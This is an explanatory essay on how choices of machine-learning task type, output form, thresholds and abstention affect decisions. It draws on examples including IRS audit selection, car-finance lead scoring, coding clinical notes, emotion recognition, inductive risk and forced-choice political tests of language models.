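| Generation | X → any finite string of symbols | A reader can interpret and judge the text | Almost nothing, but the text need not contain a claim that anyone can score |

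Developers can loosen some of these limits. Google's *Framing an ML problem*, a guide for practitioners, distinguishes naming the animal in a picture from naming all the animals in it. To name all of them, a model can make a separate yes-or-no decision about each kind of animal, so a picture can get several labels or none. An ordinary classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its classes. If the classes are "cat" and "dog" and the picture shows a fox, the model might label it "dog" with 80% confidence, and it cannot output "neither". An "other" class helps, but developers have to anticipate foxes and collect examples of them.

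### Classification and regression

The choice between classification and regression can affect whom a government investigates. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used classification models since the 1970s to help select tax returns for audit. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn et al., 2022) tested the effect of predicting how much tax each person had failed to report instead of whether the person had under-reported. The study used about 71,900 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, so its data did not depend on whom the IRS already suspected.

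The classifiers predicted whether a person had understated their tax by more than $200. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a waiter has a 90% chance of owing another $400 and a property investor has a 30% chance of owing another $50,000. A classifier ranks the waiter first because the waiter is more likely to owe over $200. A regression model predicts the expected amount, $360 for the waiter and $15,000 for the investor, so it ranks the investor first.

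Black and colleagues gave every model the same number of audits, about 1.1 million a year, and assigned them to the people with the highest predictions. Two of the models were random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees:

| Model | Unreported tax found | Audits that found little or nothing | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, similar to the agency's traditional method | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
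| Random forest, classification | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest, regression | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The random forest classifier did its task very well, rarely selecting an honest taxpayer, but it concentrated on people with lower-middle and middle incomes and selected nobody from the top fifth. Black and colleagues suggest that misreporting may be easier to predict among people with lower incomes, so a model that selects near-certain cases would select them more often. With regression, audit rates rose almost steadily with income, much as they would if the agency knew exactly what everyone owed.

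On these percentages, the switch would also raise the number of audits that find little or nothing from about 39,000 a year to about 262,000, and such audits take up honest people's time and cause them stress. Someone who thinks the state should above all avoid bothering innocent people could reasonably prefer the classifier. But the usual remedies for unfairness did not offer a good alternative. When the researchers kept classification and required various kinds of equal treatment across income groups, the tax recovered fell to between $0.53 billion and $2.75 billion, and the models still selected too few of the highest earners.

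The advantage of regression also depended on limiting the number of audits instead of their total cost. Audits in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones, many of which the IRS conducts by post. With a budget of $125 million, an agency that worked down its model's list until the money ran out would recover $2.2 billion with regression and $3.7 billion with classification. If it chose the audits with the best predicted return per dollar, regression would again recover slightly more, $21.1 billion against $19.0 billion. But nearly all the audits would then fall on people with low incomes, whichever model the agency used.

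Google uses a hypothetical video service to show a weakness of regression. The service doesn't cache videos it expects to get fewer than 30 views, uses a cheap cache for those between 30 and 50, and uses an expensive cache above that. If a video gets 30 views, a regression model incurs the same penalty for predicting 28 as for predicting 32, although only the prediction of 28 keeps the video out of the cache. Google therefore advises developers to "predict the decision" where possible, here by using the three caching options as classes, but only if the limits are fixed. Because caching limits usually change over time, Google concludes that regression is the better choice for this service, with the limits kept in the app's code, where developers can easily update them. Predicting the decision also works well only when the classes capture everything that matters to the decision. The classes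 in the audit study did not, because a limit of $200 put someone who owed $400 in the same class as someone who owed $400,000.

### Rankings and cut-offs

Black and colleagues had to turn each model's predictions into a ranking to fill a fixed number of audits. A ranking keeps only the order of the scores, so it can't show whether the person at the top is a strong candidate or merely the best of a weak group.

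Suppose that a training programme scores applicants by their predicted chance of finishing. It could accept everyone who scores at least 0.6, or it could accept the top three each week:

| | Scores | Accepted by the cut-off | Accepted by the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Week 2 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | All five | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 |

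Each rule accepts six people over the two weeks, but the rules give different results for four applicants. The ranking accepts people with scores of 0.58 and 0.55 in week 1 and rejects people with 0.75 and 0.70 in week 2, because the week 2 applicants faced stronger competition. If the scores are accurate, the programme can also expect fewer trainees to finish under the ranking, because the accepted applicants' chances of finishing add up to 4.30, compared with 4.62 under the cut-off.

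With a cut-off, the programme has to cope with the variation instead. It has one trainee in the first week and five in the second, so it needs spare teachers or a waiting list. If it has only three places, two of the five successful applicants will have to wait, and some other rule, perhaps first come, first served, will decide which two.

The choice may also affect people outside the programme. If every score in week 1 were half as high, the best applicant would have a 31% chance of finishing. The cut-off would accept nobody, but the ranking would accept the same three people as before. Accepting them might be harmless on a pottery course, but if the programme trains bus drivers and puts them on the road at once, passengers bear some of the risk.

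A ranking makes most sense when the number of places is fixed. A donated kidney helps nobody if it goes unused, so doctors need to know who comes first. Driving licences are different because one person's licence doesn't use up another's, so it would make no sense for a licensing office to pass only the best three candidates each week. Many organisations fall in between, because they could expand their capacity at some cost. If they choose a ranking, applicants bear the shortage, whereas a cut-off requires somebody to set it and then pay for however many people it lets through.

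### From matching to classification in car finance

Matching requires a score s(a, b) for each possible pair, and the usual aim is to choose the set of pairs with the highest total score. This can require some people to give up their best option. Suppose two lenders can each take one borrower. Ana has a 90% chance of approval at the first lender and 80% at the second, while Ben has 70% at the first and 10% at the second. Sending Ana to the first lender and Ben to the second gives a total of 1.0 expected loans. Swapping them raises the total to 1.5 but lowers Ana's chance to 80%.

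Passi and Barocas watched a company start with a matching problem and end up with a classification problem. The company, which they call CarCorp, collected details of people who wanted to finance a car but had low credit scores or little credit history, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

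Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some judged a lead by the person's salary, and others by whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and narrowed this down to whether the person could get financing. But dealers had different approval processes, so one might finance a person another would refuse. The teams therefore defined a good lead as one that a particular dealer would finance, and the task became matching each lead with the dealer most likely to finance it.

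To learn those preferences, the data scientists needed records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers reported which ones they had approved, and they had little reason to start. The data scientists concluded that matching was impossible without more data. They urged the company to collect it, and meanwhile looked for something else to predict.

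Credit scores seemed promising because dealers relied on them heavily. But CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads and could not legally get exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. The scores it had came from other companies as ranges, and the ranges overlapped from one company to another. One supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500, so the data scientists couldn't treat them as a single set of classes.

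Business analysts then proposed a cutoff of 500, because market research and word of mouth suggested that people with credit scores above it were much more likely to get financing. With a single cutoff, the team could put most of the score ranges into one of two groups and would not have to reconcile them. Financeability now meant a credit score above 500, and the task became classification. The team had replaced s(lead, dealer) with g(lead), a function that no longer took the dealer into account.

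The shortcut failed for leads near the line, where it mattered most. Many leads were in the 476–525 range, which straddles the line, and the models could tell which side a lead was on only slightly better than chance. Free tax data by postal area did not help. The team considered buying data from the credit bureau Experian, but the data scientist couldn't tell whether it would be useful without buying it first. Two months later, the company halted the project.

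The data scientist blamed the data, while a business analyst blamed the problem itself, saying that everyone who came to CarCorp had poor credit and that people have poor credit for thousands of different reasons. This explains well why credit scores were hard to predict, but the analyst took for granted that predicting them was the goal. By then, staff were treating credit scores, a proxy adopted for convenience, as the standard when they explained the failure.

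Matching may look fairer because a person with a credit score of 480 could still reach a dealer who lends to people like them. Under classification, CarCorp would not pass that person on to any dealer, even if some had financed similar people before. Passi and Barocas accept that matching is preferable if the aim is to give each person the best chance of a loan. But matching learns from dealers' past decisions, including any prejudice in them. A simple credit-score cutoff might lead dealers to consider people they would previously have overlooked, so classification could be preferable if the aim is to reduce existing bias. Passi and Barocas don't think it is obvious which concern is more serious.

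Based on the evidence they give, I think their argument for classification is the weaker of the two, because the dealers would still make the final decision and credit scores may be biased too.

CarCorp never deployed either version, so both effects are hypothetical. The staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of the choice. They moved from matching to classification because they lacked records of dealers' decisions and the line at 500 was a convenient substitute.

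### Tagging a sentence about walking

Sequence labelling is the usual way to find particular pieces of information in a text. *Text Chunking using Transformation-Based Learning* (Ramshaw and Marcus, 1995) showed how to find simple noun phrases by tagging every word. In the scheme that grew out of this work, B marks the beginning of a phrase, I marks a word inside it, and O marks a word outside any phrase. *Multidimensional Transformation-Based Learning* explains that three tags are enough because no phrase contains another. To label several kinds of phrase, developers add the kind to the tag, as in "B-Person".

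The scheme therefore assumes that each item is an unbroken run of words and that no two items overlap. Medical notes often violate both assumptions. Newman-Griffis, Camacho Maldonado and colleagues (2021), in *Linking Free Text Documentation of Functioning and Disability to the ICF*, give the example "Pt ambulated 300' in a clinic with a rolling walker", where "Pt" means patient and 300' is a distance in feet. They divide it into an Action (what the patient did), a Quantification (a measurement) and Assistance (a device or person that helped). The whole sentence is also a statement about mobility, so it needs two rows of tags:

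| | Pt | ambulated | 300' | in | a | clinic | with | a | rolling | walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | O | B-Action | B-Quantification | O | O | O | B-Assistance | I-Assistance | I-Assistance | I-Assistance |
| Whole | B-Mobility | I-Mobility | I-Mobility | I-Mobility | I-Mobility | I-Mobility | I-Mobility | I-Mobility | I-Mobility | I-Mobility |

A single sequence of tags can hold only one of these rows. If a developer keeps the parts, the tags no longer show where the statement about mobility begins and ends, which matters in a note that describes several activities. Keeping the whole statement instead means the walker no longer has its own tag. The dataset in *Leveraging deep active learning to identify low-resource mobility functioning information* (2023) has this nested structure throughout. Developers can train one tagger for each layer, but they have to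 know in advance how many layers they need.

Broken phrases cause a different problem. Begin-inside-outside tags cannot mark hip pain and knee pain as separate complaints in "hip and knee pain", because "hip" and "pain" are not next to each other and both complaints share the word "pain".

Even with both rows, the tags for the walking sentence leave out a lot. They don't connect the 300 feet to the walking or to the walker, so if a longer sentence gave two distances, the tags wouldn't show which one the patient covered with help. The clinic gets an O, although walking 300 feet on a smooth clinic floor is a different achievement from walking 300 feet on a rough path. And if the note had said that the patient had *not* ambulated, "ambulated" could still have received the same Action tag.

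A clinician's note may leave out what matters most to the patient. Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe two people who both report moderate difficulty walking. One has stiff knees that cause manageable discomfort in an office job, while the other has back pain and has had to give up hiking. A clinician can easily write down the difference, but a tagger would need more categories to record it.

### Two ways to code patients' functioning

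After finding a statement about walking, a system can link it to a standard code. The World Health Organization's International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF) has codes for activities such as "walking" and "changing basic body position". *Automated Coding of Under-Studied Medical Concept Domains* (Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier, 2021) compared two task types for assigning these codes, using 4,527 statements from 400 physical therapy records. Experts had given each statement one of 12 mobility codes or the label "Other".

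Under classification, the codes are just labels, and the model learns which statements tend to go with each. Under *candidate selection*, the model compares a statement with the written definition of every code and picks the most similar. This is a kind of matching in which each statement gets one partner. If x is the statement, C is the set of codes and d(c) is the definition of code c, the two tasks are:

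classification: choose the label k with the highest score sₖ(x)

candidate selection: choose the code c in C with the highest similarity between x and d(c)

The simplest measure of similarity counts shared words. In the researchers' example, "Pt gets to work on foot" reduces to four meaningful words, and a shortened definition of walking reduces to five. They share only "foot", so their similarity is 1/√(4 × 5), or about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. This method did badly because therapists' wording differs from the ICF's. It scored 29.5% on macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives rare codes the same weight as common ones. Candidate selection became competitive only when the researchers trained a neural network to adjust the representation of each definition to the statement being coded.

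The best system overall reached 84%. Classification did significantly better than candidate selection when the models received only the full statement. When the researchers also specified which words described the action, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and it almost disappeared when they excluded the "Other" cases.

The task type mattered a lot in those cases because "Other" has no definition, so candidate selection had nothing to compare a statement with. It had to assign one of the 12 codes to each of the 161 statements that experts had labeled "Other". Candidate selection assumes that the list of candidates includes every valid answer, which Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier call the "closed world assumption". Classification could learn "Other" from examples, but adding a new code to a classifier means collecting examples and retraining it, whereas candidate selection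 can in principle start from a definition. A health service with a settled list of codes would probably do better with classification, but one that expects to add communication or self-care next year has a reason to choose candidate selection and accept some loss of accuracy.

In follow-up work on records from American disability claims, Newman-Griffis and colleagues gave "Other" a makeshift definition, "Mobility other or unspecified". Classification still performed better, both on mobility and on a second set of records about self-care and domestic life.

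The follow-up also showed that real notes fit poorly into exhaustive and exclusive classes. About 4% of mobility actions had no single appropriate code. A patient who could walk "in the hallway and stairs" fitted two codes, while "cannot manage stairs" was too vague for any. Both went into "Other", which therefore mixed statements that fitted several codes with statements that fitted none. In the self-care and domestic records, one very broad code, "looking after one's health", accounted for 43.6% of all actions. It covered both exercise and drinking two shots of whiskey a day. A class this broad can make a list exhaustive, but it reveals little about the people in it.

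### Replacing classifiers and taggers with prompted generation

Many developers now skip the specialised model and give a language model written instructions. Google's guide tells practitioners that language models can frequently classify text better than models trained for the purpose. A language model produces its answer y one piece at a time, with the probability

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

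so its output space includes every label a classifier could give, along with every other possible text. Asked whether a patient can walk safely, it might answer that mobility seems somewhat limited but could improve with support. Nobody can mark that answer right or wrong without first deciding what would count against it. Developers therefore tend to ask for one of a few fixed answers, which brings back classification and its assumptions, with the classes now in the prompt.

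Liu, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Mobility Functional Status Ascertainment in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models*, used this approach on 600 clinical notes from three institutions in Minnesota and Wisconsin. They prompted Llama 3, an open model from 2024, to find mentions of five kinds of mobility in each section of a note and to decide whether the patient had an impairment. Adding worked examples to the prompt usually made the results worse. Rewriting the instructions based on earlier errors helped the model find mentions of mobility, but its scores for judging impairment fell at all three institutions.

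Many of the remaining errors were inferences. From "right hand pain, hand swelling", the model concluded that the patient had trouble carrying and handling objects. That may well be true, but the annotators had agreed to count only explicit evidence, and the note contained none. The F1 score for finding mobility information in a section was 0.695 with these inferences marked wrong, and 0.890 when Liu and colleagues counted the clinically reasonable ones as correct.

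Both scores come from the same model output. The lower one measures how well the system reports what clinicians wrote, while the higher one is closer to measuring how well it guesses what is true of the patient. A doctor looking for people who might need help could find those guesses useful, but a benefits assessor who has to cite evidence could not use them. The higher score should also be treated with some caution, because the researchers decided which inferences were reasonable after seeing the model's errors. They would have faced this question less often with a tagger, which has to attach every answer to particular words.

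Attaching an answer to particular words is difficult for a language model because it can refer to its input only by writing more text. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) found no consensus on how to do this and compared three approaches. The model can copy out the whole text with tags around the relevant words, give the positions of the first and last characters, or quote the words. When finding names of people, organisations and places, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 82.8% with tags, 81.7% with quotations and only 27.7% with positions. Writing position numbers into the input text raised the score for positions to 70.0%.

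Each method fails differently. Models count characters badly, and they tend to tidy up what they copy. Llama changed "Saint - Gaudens" to "Saint-Gaudens", so the software could not find the quotation in the original. Semin and colleagues addressed this by restricting what the model can write in a quotation. It must start with a piece of text from the input, then either continue with whatever comes next in the input or close the quotation. This guarantees that the quoted words exist, but not that they are the right ones. If "the" appears ten times, a quotation of "the" doesn't show which one is being quoted. Also asking for the number of the occurrence raised scores by roughly 30 to 50 points on an artificial test full of repeated words.

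Strict formats can also make answers worse because they prevent models from writing out their reasoning first. Without a required format, the models sometimes did this, and it could improve the result. Models that reason in a separate step avoid the problem, but they produce much longer outputs and sometimes reached the length limit before giving an answer.

Generated tags can be nested and generated quotations can overlap, so either could represent the walking sentence better than the old scheme does. But Semin and colleagues define their task as finding contiguous spans that don't overlap, so a system still has to choose between marking the whole statement about mobility and marking the walker inside it.

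## Choosing the form of the output

Two systems with the same task type can give their users very different information, because developers also choose how much of a model's result to show. Suppose a model examines a photo of a mole and calculates a 60% chance that it is harmless, a 30% chance that it is a melanoma and a 10% chance that it is another skin cancer. With these invented figures, the user could see any of the following:

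| Form of output | What the user sees | What the user learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | "Harmless" | The most probable answer | The 40% chance of cancer |
| Several labels | "Asymmetric", "irregular border" | Which listed features the model detects | How strongly they point to cancer |
| A score | "Melanoma risk: 30%" | How likely one outcome is | The risk of the other cancer |
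| A full distribution | 60%, 30% and 10% | How likely each listed answer is | Conditions that are not on the list |
| Abstention | "See a dermatologist" | That someone else should decide | Which way the model leaned |
| Free text | "Irregular border. Compare with an older photo." | Reasons, and possibilities nobody listed in advance | Often, any figure that allows comparison with other moles |

A user can work out the most probable label from the full distribution, but can't recover the distribution from the label alone. Even so, the fullest output may not be best for everybody. Someone checking a mole at home may only need to know whether to see a doctor.

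### What a list of labels assumes

Choosing a fixed list of labels commits a developer to a theory of what is being labeled. Systems that detect emotions in photos of faces often use the labels anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, a list that goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman. A developer who uses this list assumes that emotions come in a few distinct kinds and that a face shows which one a person feels. Other psychologists, following James Russell, describe feelings by how pleasant and how energetic they are. A developer who accepted that view would have the model output a number for each of these instead of a label.

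The link between facial expressions and emotions is also in dispute. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and concluded that people express the same emotion in many ways, and that similar facial movements can express different emotions. People scowl when angry, but also when concentrating. Labelling every scowl as anger would therefore give a model a poor proxy for how the people in the photos felt.

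*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) found that research papers on automatic gender recognition nearly always treated gender as binary. Most also treated it as fixed for life and detectable from the body. A system with only the labels "male" and "female" cannot correctly classify a non-binary person, however well developers train it. Adding a third label would address only part of the criticism, since the system would still guess people's gender from their appearance.

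Coarse labels can still be useful. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used the labels "female" and "male" to test three commercial classifiers. The highest error rates for each group were 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that two labels don't capture the complexity of gender, but the products used those labels, so a test of them had to as well. An audit of hiring may have a similar reason to use coarse labels, because employers who discriminate act on the gender they perceive. This defence works better for statistics about groups than for decisions about individuals, because a crude label makes an audit less precise but can shut somebody out of a changing room if a system uses it to control access.

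Some of these systems have since disappeared or become illegal. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw tools that inferred emotion, gender and age from faces. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

A message may need more than one emotion label. Someone who writes "glad it's over, but I'll miss you all" is both happy and sad. A system that picks one of six emotions for each message has six possible outputs, while a system that decides separately whether each emotion is present has 2⁶, or 64. The second design lets users see mixed feelings, but the developer has to set six cut-offs instead of taking the highest score, and some of the 64 combinations may make little sense.

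### A single score or separate outcomes

A score shows differences of degree that labels hide, but it can combine several things a user would want to weigh separately. In Newman-Griffis's hypothetical transplant case, the first system gives each patient one score for expected health after the operation. Most clinicians combine this score with laboratory results, the patient's distance from the hospital and the size of the organ. Some distrust it and review the records themselves, often arriving at different priorities. After a year, an audit finds that the system recommends urban patients more often than rural ones. Patients who miss out, and their families, get little explanation.

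The second system, which predicts separate health outcomes, would let clinicians see differences that a single score can hide. Suppose Rosa has a 90% chance of surviving the first year and a 50% chance of staying out of hospital, while Sam has a 70% chance of each. If the two outcomes count equally, Rosa and Sam both score 70. If survival counts three times as much as staying out of hospital, Rosa scores 80 and Sam still scores 70. A clinician who sees only the two scores of 70 can't tell that the tie depends on how somebody chose to weight the outcomes.

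In Newman-Griffis's scenario, the developers train the second system on the final ranking of patients. If the ranking is the only training signal, the output called "survival" may not match how many patients survive. The developers would need to test each component against its own recorded outcome before a clinician could rely on it.

Separate scores can also hide uncertainty. Suppose two patients each have a life expectancy of five years. One will almost certainly live between four and six years, while the other has an even chance of dying within weeks or living about ten years. A full distribution would show this difference, which the average hides. A patient who wants to see a daughter graduate in three years would prefer the first prognosis, while one who wants to see a daughter turn 30 in eight years would prefer the second.

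Even a detailed output covers only the question its designers chose. The AI system AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Boge, in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, points out that biologists also want to know which forces fold a protein and how it folds so quickly. AlphaFold2's output doesn't include this information, and its loss function mainly penalises errors in geometry. Later experiments by others suggest that the model may have learned something about the energy of protein structures, so it may contain relevant information that its output doesn't show. Boge doesn't find this trade-off very worrying, because the developers knowingly prioritised prediction. It is worse for a research team to be mistaken about which aim its system serves.

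### Thresholds and abstention

If a model gives the mole a 30% chance of being a melanoma, someone still has to decide whether that is enough for a biopsy. Let p be the probability of melanoma, c_FP the cost of a false alarm (an unnecessary biopsy) and c_FN the cost of a miss (an untreated melanoma). If correct decisions cost nothing, then

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × c_FP

expected cost of not acting = p × c_FN

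Acting is at least as good as waiting when (1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN. Rearranging gives the threshold rule:

act when p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, it is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Take 100 moles that each have a 30% chance of being a melanoma, and let a false alarm cost 1:

| Threshold | Biopsies | Misses | False alarms | Total cost | Correct decisions |
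|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 × 9 = 270 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 70 | 70 × 1 = 70 | 30 |

The lower threshold cuts the cost by almost three quarters, although it also cuts accuracy by more than half. A developer who tuned the threshold for accuracy would choose the worse policy.

People can agree on what to do without agreeing on exactly how bad each error is. At a probability of 30%, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever a miss is more than 7/3 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss is five times as bad and someone who thinks it is fifty times as bad would both order the biopsy.

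The rule works only if the probabilities match reality. If only 5 of the 100 moles were melanomas, the total cost would be 95 with a biopsy for everyone and 45 with no biopsies. The costs must also be the same for every patient, and the clinic must be able to perform as many biopsies as the rule requires.

Abstention adds a third choice, which is to refer the patient to a dermatologist. Suppose that the dermatologist always makes the right decision, and that the time and delay of a referral count as a loss of 0.5. For a patient with a 30% risk, the expected loss is 0.7 with an immediate biopsy and 2.7 with no action, so referring all 100 patients gives the lowest total loss, 50. With these values, the system should abstain whenever the risk is between about 5.6% and 50%. If long queues raise the loss from a referral to 0.8, an immediate biopsy becomes the better choice for the 100 patients.

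How often a system should abstain depends partly on who is available to take over. If a system abstains more often for patients with darker skin because its training data contains few of them, those patients will wait longer, even if the system makes no more errors about them. Developers also need to reward abstention during training, since language models trained without that reward tend to guess.

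### Inductive risk

Where to set a threshold depends on how bad each error is. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the same is true of accepting scientific conclusions. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it is. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on the consequences of being wrong. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel later called the danger of such errors *inductive risk*.

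*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) extended the argument to earlier stages of research. In one of its examples, pathologists examined slides of rat livers to find out whether dioxin causes cancer. Some slides were borderline, and dioxin looks more dangerous if the pathologists count those as tumours than if they don't. The same problem can affect machine learning, because a model trained on the pathologists' labels learns to classify borderline slides as they did.

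Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, not accept or reject them, and leave decisions to the people who have to act. In his example, a doctor is considering a polio vaccine for a child and a vet is considering the same vaccine for a monkey. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the vaccine contains active virus (the numbers here are invented). If the doctor thinks giving a contaminated dose is 99 times as bad as withholding a clean one, the vaccine should be withheld when the chance of contamination is above 1%, so the child doesn't get it. If the vet thinks it is only 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%, so the monkey does. A scientist who just declared the vaccine safe or unsafe would be making the wrong decision for one of them.

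Rudner had already answered this reply in 1953. Saying that the probability is 2% means accepting another hypothesis, that it is 2%, and the evidence for that is incomplete too. A defender of Jeffrey can say that reporting a probability doesn't mean accepting it as certain, and that a scientist can give a range. This is reasonable, but it doesn't remove every judgement. If the range is 0.5% to 5%, the doctor's threshold falls inside it, and someone has to decide whether to do more tests. The figures may also depend on earlier decisions about borderline slides.

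Jeffrey's proposal also depends on the form in which scientists are allowed to report. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion by considering how advisers have to communicate their results. An adviser who must call a risk "low", "medium" or "high" has to decide which way to round, and rounding up is safer if underestimating the risk would do more harm than overestimating it.

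Designers can have good reasons to limit what users see. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a child-welfare tool that shows staff four levels of risk instead of a precise score. Its designers wanted to prevent each worker from applying a different threshold. Jeffrey would let the doctor and the vet choose differently because their situations differ, but two child-welfare workers with similar cases should probably make the same decision. But the levels make a child just above a cut-off look quite different from one just below it, and the designers have made a judgement that the workers might have made differently.

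Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, concludes that values affect how a model is built as well as how it is used. In his example, a bank classifying loan applicants can reject someone who would have repaid or accept someone who won't. A bank that values growth will assign a higher cost to the first error, and a cautious bank to the second. In cost-sensitive training, developers use those costs to train the model, so the same data can produce different models for the two banks.

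That argument is strongest when a model outputs only a decision, as Karaca's loan model does. If a model outputs reliable probabilities, its developers can do much of what Jeffrey wanted and let each bank apply its own threshold. Karaca agrees with Jeffrey that measuring how well a model fits its test data doesn't require social values, although deciding whether the fit is good enough does.

Karaca also regards the choice of performance measure as largely free of social values. For rare conditions, he recommends the F1 score over plain accuracy, because a model that says nobody has cancer can be 99% accurate if only 1% of patients have it. But F1 is equal to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, so it penalises a miss and a false alarm equally. Suppose 100 patients in a large group have cancer:

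| | Cancers found | Misses | False alarms | F1 | Cost if a miss is nine times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 10 | 90 | 0.64 | 180 |
| Model B | 60 | 40 | 10 | 0.71 | 370 |

A hospital that picks the model with the higher F1 score gets the one that does twice as much harm by the hospital's own standard. So choosing a measure seems to involve a judgement about how much harm each kind of error does, even if nobody discusses it.

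Biddle (2020) applies similar reasoning to tools that predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. He argues that designing these tools involves trade-offs that reflect values and sometimes affect groups unequally. *On Predicting Recidivism* examines Wisconsin v. Loomis, in which a defendant challenged a court's use of one such tool, COMPAS. COMPAS reports a score from 1 to 10, based on how the person compares with a reference group, and labels it low, medium or high. A judge can't apply the threshold rule to a score of 8 without knowing what share of people with that score reoffend. COMPAS therefore doesn't fit Jeffrey's division of labour, because it gives the judge the company's categories instead of a probability.

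Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, thinks that some versions of the general argument that machine learning must involve values, because data never determine a single model, reach their conclusion too quickly. Algorithm designers often have good reasons for their choices that concern only accurate prediction. But he also finds that putting those reasons into practice inevitably brings in other value judgements. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, objects to locating values only in the data and the final decision, because this ignores the design choices in between.

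Inductive risk can matter even when nobody sets a threshold. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a scientific competition in which researchers tried, with little success, to predict how children's lives would turn out. If people wrongly conclude that life outcomes are hard to predict, governments may pass up useful policies. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money on tools that fail the people they are supposed to help.

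### Forced choice and open answers

Tests of political opinions in language models show how much a short list of permitted answers can affect the result. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examines the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". The test allows four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the twelve earlier studies that gave this test to language models used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four.

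When Röttger and colleagues listed the four options without insisting on a choice, even the most compliant of their ten models failed to choose for about a quarter of the statements. Four models, three of them versions of GPT, never gave a valid answer. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 95 included an emphatic statement that the model couldn't express an opinion, and 63 included arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice excluded the response that many models gave by default, though some earlier researchers had said it also revealed a model's underlying views.

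The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and a small model from the company Mistral to write a longer text, such as a blog post, clearly agreeing or disagreeing with each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed with them in open text. The Mistral model did the same for 23 statements. No statement moved from disagreement to agreement. Multiple choice may make models more likely to agree, or open writing may make them more likely to disagree, and this experiment can't distinguish the two. Both versions required a stance, so a tendency to stay neutral doesn't explain the difference.

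Small changes to the wording of the opening question also moved the models' political positions by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Open-ended answers were slightly more stable than multiple-choice ones, but each model still gave contradictory answers on at least ten statements when the writing task changed.

These models are now old, but later work has found similar problems. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan and Casper, 2025) tested the cultural values of leading models and found that the results changed greatly depending on how the questions were presented. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared methods of getting closed-ended answers from models that simulate individual survey participants, and found significant differences between the methods. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) used Qwen3-14B to predict people's answers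 to questions about retirement. When the model had to choose from 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, its answers clustered around a few values. When it could give any number from 0 to 100, the distribution was smoother and looked more natural, but the model underestimated the average in both cases.

The format doesn't always matter this much. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters in 500 scenarios and choose one of three ways of handling their emotions. When the researchers had it rate each option from 1 to 5 instead, the link between personality and behaviour stayed largely the same. But both versions offered the same three options, so the comparison can't show whether the model would have chosen a fourth.

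*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, describes the direction of the effect as disputed. It cites one study in which multiple-choice answers looked close to random after researchers corrected for the order and labelling of the options, and another in which cultural patterns grew stronger when researchers removed the fixed choices. The findings may be compatible, since multiple choice could hide patterns that open answers reveal.

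Researchers use forced choice for practical reasons. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses millions of answers to the Political Compass Test, and open answers on that scale would take far more computing. It also cites evidence that models lean in the same political direction across different tests. This consistency supports rough comparisons between models, but gives less reason to trust a model's measured position on any particular statement.

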